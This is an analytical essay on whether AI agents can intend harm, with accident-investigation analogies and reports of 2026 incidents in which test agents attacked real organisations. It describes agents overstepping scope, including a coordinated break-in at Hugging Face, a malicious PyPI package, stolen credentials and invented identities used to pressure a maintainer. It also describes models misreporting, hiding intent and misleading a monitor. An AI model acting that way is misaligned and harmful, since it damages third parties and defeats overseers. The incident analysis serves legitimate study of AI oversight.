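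The most detailed request for access came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to track all such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. For a more thorough inquiry, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes.

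METR mainly asks what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The NTSB did not get that far with EgyptAir 990, but BEA did something similar when it traced the co-pilot's decision back through his medical certificates.

The actual investigation was much smaller. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on events between 7 and 13 July. They could not query the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing *The New York Times*, says that OpenAI dictated the terms. A regulation reproduced by FindLaw gives the NTSB first right of access to wreckage, so an airline can't decide which parts of a crashed plane to show it. This legal power is probably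 the most important thing the AI inquiry lacked, and giving it to AI investigators would not require deciding whether an AI system can intend harm.

Annex 13 defines an accident without regard to intent, and that approach would also carry over easily to AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused real-world harm, or could have done so but didn't. The break-in meets that definition whatever the agents were trying to do. The case of the agent in training that took full control of its machine to change the time on a post arguably meets it too.

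Existing law was less helpful. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that California officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends requiring one for serious incidents and near misses, including those during training and testing. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, which would serve some of the same purposes as a flight recorder.

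The separation of safety from blame is harder to copy. By September, Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena over what his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight". Senator Josh Hawley had opened a probe, calling OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and objecting to redactions in its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Blumenthal's letter raised the possibility of a federal crime. These inquiries may well be justified, but they give a company good reason to tell voluntary investigators as little as it can. GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection if they report early and candidly.

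### Where a pilot differs from an AI agent

If the Germanwings co-pilot had survived, prosecutors could have charged him, and his employer could have blamed him for the crash. An AI agent can't be charged because it isn't a legal person. If Congress copied the NTSB's rule exactly for AI, a break-in that an agent carried out on its own would probably not count as an "intentional criminal act", and the safety investigators would keep priority unless there was evidence that a human was responsible. Any criminal inquiry would have to look at the developer and its staff, who are also the people the safety investigators most need to talk to. Aviation has some of this problem too, since the French manslaughter investigation concerned people who were still alive. But with AI, the only possible culprits outside that group are people who misused or attacked the system.

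Airbus also didn't build the co-pilot. It could advise BEA on the aircraft without having to defend its part in forming his intentions. An AI developer supplies both the aircraft and the pilot, so to speak, and any inquiry into an agent's motives is an inquiry into the developer's own work. That strengthens the case for independence. It also gives investigators opportunities that BEA never had. They can search the record of how the agent learned to behave as it did, and with ablation tests they can check whether a suspected cause really was one. (Retraining a large model is expensive, so they would probably have to settle for smaller versions of the experiment.)

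Self-reporting may fail in a similar way, though for different reasons. The co-pilot hid his illness at least partly because he could have lost his career. If a developer penalises a model in training for reporting that it broke a rule, but still rewards it for finishing the task, the model may learn to break the rule without reporting it.

The last difference is that an AI model can be copied. The co-pilot's death ended the danger he personally posed, but a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and whatever led one copy to break the rules is likely to be present in the rest. In that respect, the agent is more like a defective part fitted to every plane of the same type than a rogue pilot. A second copy may also be a poor substitute for the second person in the cockpit, because it could share the first copy's aims.

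Because an AI model can be copied, investigators can put the same "pilot" back into the same situation as often as they like, if they are given the model. OpenAI's decision to lock its model away was a reasonable precaution, similar to grounding a fleet. But an aviation authority that grounds a fleet still lets investigators examine the planes.

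## Can an AI system intend harm in the sense that accident definitions exclude?

The BEA could investigate why the Germanwings co-pilot crashed his plane because nobody doubted that he had reasons. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether an AI agent has reasons or intentions. This matters for a definition like the US military's, which covers only "unintentional" death, injury or damage. If an agent can't intend anything, the definition covers the harm it causes unless a person intended that harm. If an agent can intend harm, the definition might not cover the harm it intends.

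The definitions quoted so far leave intention undefined. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of it, and today's AI agents satisfy some much better than others.

### What philosophers think intention requires

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called an action intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in roughly the sense that asks for the person's reason. The question doesn't apply if the person can answer "I did not know I was doing that". An action has many true descriptions, so it can be intentional under one and not under another. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* gives the example of someone who intentionally throws a baseball in the air and, by the same action, unintentionally breaks a window.

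An agent that breaks into a server may intend to get access but not to damage the company. In the IAEA's definition, "unintended" describes the event, while in the Pentagon's, "unintentional" describes the damage. So even if everyone agreed that the agent's intentions count, the same break-in could fall outside the IAEA's definition and inside the Pentagon's.

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house's supply. Suppose he knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe doesn't think this answer makes the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), by contrast, holds that a man who keeps pumping for pay poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. An AI agent that breaks a rule to finish its task is often more like this man than like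 a murderer.

An AI agent can usually explain in fluent English why it acted, but the explanation may not be true. Anscombe thought that people can say what they are doing without observing themselves, but a model's account of itself may be no better than a bystander's guess. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of recent AI incidents, treats an agent's written reasoning as an account of its behaviour and not as a report of its motive, because such reasoning can misrepresent how the agent reached its decision. The study also notes that this reasoning has an advantage over human testimony, because the agent writes it before acting, while criminologists usually collect an offender's explanation afterwards.

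Anscombe also compared a shopper's list with one made by a detective who follows the shopper. As Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe, if the list and the basket don't match, the detective changes the list and the shopper changes the basket. A model that only predicts text is like the detective. An agent that keeps editing a program until it passes a test is more like the shopper, because it changes the world to fit a target.

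Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, was more concerned with causes. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises his account as saying that a person acts on a "pro-attitude", roughly a want, together with a belief, and that the pair both makes sense of the action and causes it. The agent that split a $90 refund would need something that works like a want (to close the complaint) and something that works like a belief (that two $45 refunds need no approval), and together these would have to have caused the refunds.

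Researchers can partly test for such causes. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), they tried to read sub-goals out of language models. They also intervened on the models and scored whether the resulting text agreed with a chosen sub-goal. If changing an internal state reliably changes what a model does, that state is probably a cause of the behaviour. It is harder to say whether the state is a want or a belief. According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), some philosophers would say that an AI system believes something if it has the right internal representation of it. But whether AI systems have mental states remains contentious.

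For harm to be intentional, the intention also has to cause it in the right way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone intends to shake as a signal to an accomplice, and this makes them so nervous that they shake involuntarily. Their intention caused the shaking, but they didn't shake intentionally. Suppose an AI agent plans to overload a server, and the thousands of requests it sends while researching the plan overload the server first. The plan led to the overload, but the agent didn't overload the server intentionally, because it never carried out the plan.

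Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, thinks of intentions as plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that intentions control conduct, resist reconsideration and give us a starting point for working out means. They should also be consistent with each other and with our beliefs. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train works out how to get to the station and stops considering a nine o'clock meeting. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that this idea became foundational in AI through the belief-desire-intention framework.

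AI agents meet Bratman's standard fairly well. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) asked an agent to build a small web service with a login system, then obstructed it with missing software, refused permissions, conflicting network ports and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it almost never repeated a failed command unchanged. It succeeded more often when it faced all four problems at once than in the mildest trials, apparently because small fixes were hopeless and it had to try a completely different approach, such as another programming language.

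This persistence may not have required any commitment, since the original instruction presumably stayed in the agent's input throughout. Agents are also less consistent than Bratman's planners should be. Keshet (2026) observes in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep promises and then justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. An agent's plan may also last for only one task, so it may not have to fit with other intentions as a person's plan does.

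Daniel Dennett's test is the easiest to pass. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent could work it out from the machine's physical state (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but the best chess computers were already too complicated for either. The opponent would do better to assume that the machine wants to win and look for the most rational move (the intentional stance).

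At that point Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the machine works as a way to predict its behaviour, and left open whether it really has them. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and argued that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". An AI agent would probably qualify. But Dennett also applied the strategy to thermostats, which suggests that passing his test may not show much.

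### The case against

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that current AI agents "do not have intentions in the way that humans do". They don't argue for this at length because their main concern is its consequences. Many laws make liability depend on a state of mind, so a company might escape liability by having a program do what it would otherwise pay a person to do. For example, a public figure suing for defamation in the United States has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In their view, a chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone has no such state of mind.

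Ayres and Balkin therefore want the law to hold the people behind AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care. Where the law requires intent, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They think the best reason for considering a human defendant's state of mind is to protect liberty, since people who fear a lawsuit may keep quiet about things worth saying. That reason doesn't apply to programs, which have no liberty to protect.

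Copying this presumption into an accident definition would be a mistake. Treating a program as if it intended harm makes it easier to hold a company responsible in a lawsuit, but if a standard covers only unintentional harm, the same presumption could exclude the harm from the standard, and perhaps from the records that engineers learn from. Under Ayres and Balkin's premise that programs have no intentions, the standard would still cover the harm.

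Lemieux and Abouzeid reach a similar position from criminology. They analysed 18 documented incidents and call the agents "deviant, not criminal". Calling something a crime implies intent and guilt, which they believe the systems lack. Deviance requires only that an agent broke a rule that someone held, such as the user, the developer or the owner of a computer it entered. When they write that an agent "believed" or "sought" something, they report the text of its reasoning and make no claim about its mind.

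Lemieux and Abouzeid also separate the evidence that an agent did something from the evidence about why. For most of the incidents, they were highly confident that an agent was responsible, but the only explanation they were equally confident in came from an economic experiment on pricing. Their account draws on the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people improvise when those around them value a goal more than the legitimate ways of reaching it. An agent that can't solve its task by permitted means but can reach a leaked password is in a structurally similar position, though they don't claim that the same mechanism is at work.

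They assign the AI system no blame and no duty to prevent harm, because it doesn't control the conditions that produced its conduct. They give most of the duties to developers, and some to the partners who run tests, the people who operate agents and the platforms that agents use. This seems like a sound way to allocate prevention, but it doesn't show that agents lack intent. Their method doesn't settle that question, yet they assume agents lack intent when they choose "deviant" over "criminal".

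Keshet argues that systems such as language models can't be morally responsible. A thermometer's reading of 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks that a language model's outputs get their meaning from people in the same way. Keshet also argues that the model doesn't choose its words in the relevant sense, because it draws each one from a probability distribution, and randomness doesn't make it the author of the result. Fourie reports that some researchers go further and deny that language models are agents at all, because they think an agent must maintain its own boundaries and have norms that come from its own conditions of existence.

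### Replies

Part of Keshet's argument relies on an incomplete description of training, in which models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in existing text and sampling happens only afterwards. Agents also sample whole attempts at a task during reinforcement learning, so their behaviour depends on what worked as well as on patterns in human writing. This doesn't give them commitments of their own. But Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, and a system could fall well short of that and still have intentions in some weaker sense.

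Gervais and Nay argue that whether an AI system intends harm shouldn't depend on what happens inside it, because courts have never needed to find an inner mental state. In one well-known American case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' knowledge and intentions to them. It isn't obvious why attributed intent should be enough for a corporation but not for an AI agent.

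*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that behaviour that invites talk of intentions isn't evidence that a system has them. Gervais and Nay can accept this, because they ask only whether treating an agent's conduct as intentional serves a particular legal purpose. They still want people to bear the responsibility, so in practice their position is closer to Ayres and Balkin's than the titles of the two papers suggest. They say the law treats intentional conduct differently partly because it signals a different kind of risk, a function of intent that safety engineers should recognise.

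### Why exclude deliberate acts at all?

We can likewise ask what a committee gains by leaving deliberate acts out of its definition of an accident. Three reasons seem plausible. Deliberate actors search for weaknesses and adapt, past failure rates don't predict what they will do, and courts can blame and punish them. A thermostat and a chess program are useful test cases because Dennett was willing to describe both as having goals, and hardly anyone thinks either has a mind.

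Defences that work well against random faults can fail against something that searches and adapts. Suppose a plant has five gaps in its defences, and a random fault has a 1% chance each year of getting through each one. Closing four of them cuts the yearly risk from about 5% to 1%. But an intruder who tries every gap will find the fifth, so closing the other four may do little more than delay the intruder. A chess program similarly looks for another attack when its opponent blocks one, and it doesn't need to feel anything about winning to do this.

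The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a way to distinguish an animal from a thermostat. An animal looks for food in many different ways, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers them all, so saying that it wants food is informative. One mechanism explains every movement of a thermostat's switch, so saying that it wanted the room to be warmer adds nothing. If someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the boiler for longer, but if the boiler breaks, it doesn't try another way to heat the room. Gervais and Nay's agent was much more like the animal, since little besides the goal connected its various attempts.

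Failure rates can mislead even if a system has no mind. Dennett points out that we can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance. Past failure rates are a good guide to how often thermostat switches will stick or a chess computer's power supply will fail, but they don't help an opponent predict the computer's attack, because it attacks when it is working properly. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task may likewise be doing what training rewarded.

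This point is weaker for an AI agent than for a burglar, because a developer can give the same agent the same task thousands of times and count the results. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the UK's AI Security Institute did this on a small scale and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Such a rate is useful while the model, the task and the safeguards stay the same, but like last year's figures for burgled doors, it can mislead once someone acts on it. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore recommend checking after every new countermeasure whether agents have switched to another route.

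Blame is different because it requires something much closer to a mind. Keshet's argument applies here, and even a critic who rejects it would struggle to say what blaming a chess program could achieve. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any current AI technology meets the threshold for moral agency.

Punishment deters people who expect it, but Lemieux and Abouzeid found no equivalent in the incidents they studied. Developers can penalise a model during training, which changes its behaviour, but not always in the way they want. In an experiment that Lemieux and Abouzeid cite, researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave.

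| | Searches for weaknesses and adapts? | Do past failure rates mislead? | Can a court blame and punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Rarely | No |
| Chess program | Yes, but only within the rules of chess | Yes, about its moves | No |
| AI agent | Yes, with whatever tools it has | Often, once tasks or safeguards change | No |
| Burglar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answer depends on why the definition excludes deliberate acts. If a committee excluded them so that the police and courts could deal with the culprit, the exclusion has no point when an AI agent acts on its own. People at the developer may have been careless, but carelessness is an ordinary cause of accidents. Everyday usage seems to follow this reasoning. When a bull gores a farmer, most people would call it a farm accident, even if the bull charged on purpose.

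If the committee excluded deliberate acts because its methods don't work against an opponent who searches for weaknesses, that reason applies to AI agents too. It is a reason to borrow methods from security, as Hänninen and colleagues did for their mine, but not to stop treating the event as a safety failure. Handing the whole case to a security team might also work poorly if the team looks for a human attacker, as Hugging Face did at first.

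One could object that a definition should be read literally, whatever its authors wanted it to achieve. If an agent has intentions in Dennett's sense, "unintentional" excludes harm that it intends. A committee could avoid this reading by adding "by any person", but then the classification would depend entirely on what people intended, and the developer usually has the best evidence of that. Großmann (2026) warns in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that nobody can observe intentions directly, and that almost any harm can later be described as "unintended" unless someone fixes the relevant intention independently of the outcome. A committee that adds the phrase should therefore require developers to write down, before a test begins, what they want the agent to do and which methods they would not accept.

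## What do the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show about intent?

On Anscombe's account, people don't do something intentionally if they don't know they are doing it. An AI agent that is trying to get into a server may therefore hack into a company unintentionally, if it doesn't know that the server is real or that it has no permission. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had attacked real organisations or people. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and Anthropic could rerun its models from the middle of an attack with some of the facts changed.

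The agents were trying to solve hacking exercises, and they plainly meant to get into the systems they attacked. What is in doubt is whether they knew that they had no right to be there. (An agent "knows" something here if it has the information and can use it to decide what to do. It needn't be conscious.)

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that require an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. Roughly 30% to 40% of the exercises can't be solved that way. Wijk and colleagues found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, and that many found a message board that other agents had improvised on a shared server. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

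One might guess that they wanted to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held back because they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. (Many had more than one motive.)

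The agents were apparently wrong about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it already had. The attack was purposeful, but it rested on a mistaken belief that it would help. That mistake gave the agents no reason to think they had permission. One of them wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise.

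A few agents held back. One declined to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds, though it went on using stolen credentials. A third sought the board's permission to email a researcher to ask for data, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulative. Such restraint was rare, but it suggests that the agents could recognise a limit and keep to it when they chose to. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no case in which an agent tried to.

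These findings are less reliable than the numbers make them look. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They didn't have time to check the count of motives closely, and their finding that agents knew they were out of scope comes from a search of only 10 to 30 transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified as experiments. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report.

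Some of the behaviour may also have a more innocent explanation. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so some may have treated requests on the board as legitimate instructions. The investigation's agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### Anthropic changes its mind

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which versions of its AI model, Claude, had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic's prompts had described the tests as simulations with no internet access, but a misunderstanding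 with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The models' output described the real systems they found as part of the exercise, and Anthropic accepted that this was what they believed.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two preliminary findings about the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's full assessment, published in September, used the labels "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" and added a fourth incident, from January. The company also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

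Anthropic uses "biased reasoning" to mean that a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. It uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Recklessness normally means *knowingly* taking an unjustified risk, but Anthropic's definition doesn't require knowledge of the risk. A model could therefore be reckless in Anthropic's sense while being honestly mistaken about where it was. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat both labels as names for patterns of behaviour, not traits, which seems right. The evidence about what the models knew comes from Anthropic's experiments.

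### How Anthropic tested what a model believed

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had the task of breaking into a fictional company. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that check new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the live database of the company that owned it.

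Early on, the model wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then rejected this objection, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026, which it treated as evidence that the environment was staged. It later looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that it needed to register an account. By then, a human contestant would probably have begun to question whether the environment was simulated.

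Anthropic started by reading the model's written reasoning and then tried four other methods.

For the first, researchers showed fresh copies of the same model each response that the model had received from a computer during the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the responses as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified them as such only 1% of the time. It had described them as part of a simulation 72% of the time, and otherwise did not address whether the system was real.

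Anthropic concludes that the context had biased the model, but the comparison with fresh copies probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies hadn't seen the prompt that said there was no internet access. Office workers told to expect a fire drill can reasonably interpret an alarm differently from those who weren't. The fresh copies were also answering a direct question, while the original model was making remarks in passing.

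The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and inserted a message asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although it had seen far more evidence by then that the internet was real. The prompt hadn't changed, so it can't explain the drop. The model acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

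The third method, resampling, comes closest to a controlled experiment. Researchers copied the transcript up to a chosen point, edited the latest evidence, and let the model continue from there many times. Another AI model then graded whether each continuation still included the harmful action. Since the rest of the transcript stayed the same, any consistent difference in behaviour should be due to the edit.

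When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 11% of continuations. With stronger signs of a real internet, that share rose to about 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. If it had been acting on a mistaken belief that the target was simulated, it should have gone ahead less often as that belief weakened. In one continuation, the model said that this looked like the real PyPI, or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

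However, when the researchers inserted a line stating as a certainty that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. It stopped 90% of the time if a reminder to stay within the scope of the task was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder had come three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly out of something like momentum.

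Finally, the researchers used interpretability tools, which try to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 234 steps, the model's written reasoning referred to the environment as simulated. In 44 of those steps, one of the tools produced a description of the environment as real. This hints that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but the tool's descriptions are sometimes false, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive. Elsewhere, the tool described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated at that moment, so the tool may have been describing the text.

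Together, the experiments suggest that Mythos 5 was reckless in the ordinary sense, like a hunter who thinks a rustling in a bush might be a person and fires anyway. The hunter isn't trying to shoot anyone and would have lowered the gun if someone had shouted, but has still done something worse than make a mistake. The main doubt is how far Mythos 5 recognized the danger. It acknowledged a possible effect on real people or systems in only 17% of answers when it had seen the stronger evidence and 10% when it had not, and the margins of error overlap.

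### Different models, different errors

The models in the other incidents went wrong in different ways, and the resampling experiments bring this out better than their written reasoning does.

| Model | What it took its target to be | What stopped it | What usually didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet | Strong signs that the internet was real |
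| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | An instruction from the operator that access was prohibited | A record showing that the business was years old |
| Internal research model | Part of a simulated internet, until it noticed a real company's name | A sentence, inserted into its own reasoning, saying the target was real | Seeing the real company's name |

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. When asked follow-up questions, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to access the company's systems 75% of the time. It had guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, so its error was mainly about permission.

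The resampling results fit this explanation. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the model's rate of engagement with the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. A prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. The mistake seems genuine but careless. The model had downloaded users' data and deleted an account. It questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns, and when the researchers asked who had granted permission, it always answered that nobody had.

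After 24 hours, the test environment shut down the machine that the internal research model was targeting. The model then spent about 50,000 tokens, the length of a short book, testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet. It broke into a neighbouring system, later recognised the name of a real company, and stopped. In July, Anthropic had presented the model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. But when the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

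A low rate like that doesn't show how long the attack would have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping during each further ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945^10). But if whatever made it continue once would make it continue again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

When researchers told the same model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running. It eventually broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it assumed was part of the exercise, and read one person's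 private information. In both cases, what looks like determination came partly from the lack of a working way to quit.

### The replication

Seven runs are too few to show how a model usually behaves, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic presents this as an improvement, but both rates are higher than those of the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which were 21% and 22%. Mythos 5 therefore looks more like an unusually bad model than part of a steady decline in harmful actions.

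The replication provides little evidence about intent. Whenever a model did serious harm, it had written that the situation was fake in some way, and this time it was right. An AI auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

A separate simulation, modelled on the attack on Hugging Face, gives better evidence of where such behaviour comes from. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that training that rewards results however they are achieved can produce an agent willing to attack outsiders.

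Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it relied heavily on AI models to grade the results. It signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published its findings. Its later publications on Anthropic are about other matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the company's August risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

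### Deception in the British tests

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so nobody had told them that the internet was unavailable. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of its 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

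In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

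The agent could not have invented a false identity by accident. It must have predicted what the maintainer would believe, and its editing suggests that it expected an objection. But if the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its deception was closer to a bluff in poker, which isn't wrong because all the players have agreed to the game. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

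Impossible tasks were only part of the cause. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. In others, the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. Those runs are harder to excuse on the grounds that the agent had no legitimate option.

### Telling a mistake from a purpose

Persistence, planning and skill don't distinguish an agent that mistakenly thinks it has permission from one that knows it doesn't. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it thought had agreed to take part, and it was just as methodical as it would have been if it had known otherwise. A detailed plan in the logs shows that the agent had a goal, but not whether it knew that the target was off limits.

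The most useful evidence of intent is how an agent responds when someone corrects its supposed mistake. Opus 4.7 largely stopped once it learned that it had no permission, as one would expect if it had misunderstood. Mythos 5 carried on despite strong evidence against its supposed belief and stopped only when it was certain. Whether an agent tried to find out the truth also matters. The internal research model ran tests, though it interpreted the results with a bias, while Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically. Another sign is whether an agent takes a legitimate exit when it has one. Restraint elsewhere counts against a claim of ignorance, as with the agents that vetoed an email to a researcher while their peers were ransacking a company's servers.

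A model's own account is much weaker evidence. Mythos 5's answers changed with the wording of the question and with who was supposedly going to read them. Its written reasoning also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic uses to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour, and the July announcement had contained much the same error. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through the monitor, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed and it saw little besides the actions.

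This caution also applies to the Hugging Face agents, because an agent's confession is its own account, just as its excuse is. They look like the clearest case of agents that knew they were doing wrong, but the evidence is mostly what they wrote. Their conduct is consistent with knowing, since they put great effort into making their solutions look legitimate to the scorer. But OpenAI had closed off access to the model behind most of the attack, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't rerun it with altered evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether plainly stating that Hugging Face was off limits would have stopped those agents, as a similar statement stopped Opus 4.7.

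This makes an agent's intent an awkward basis for classifying incidents. If an accident had to be unintended by both the agent and the developer, Anthropic would have had good reason to classify the PyPI attack as an accident in July and to reconsider six weeks later, in September, even though nothing about the attack or its victims had changed.

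## Does it matter whether the harm was a means or a side effect?

An agent that knows a server is off limits may still have no interest in most of the harm it does there. Suppose an agent is working its way into a company's network when the main server goes down and cuts off the company's customers. The outage could have any of four relations to the agent's goal:

- It was the agent's end. The agent wanted the server offline and had no further purpose.
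- It was a means. With the main server down, the company switched to a backup with weaker protection, and the agent could get into that.
- It was a known side effect. The agent expected its downloads to overload the server and went ahead.
- It was an unknown side effect. The agent had no idea that the server was so close to its limit.

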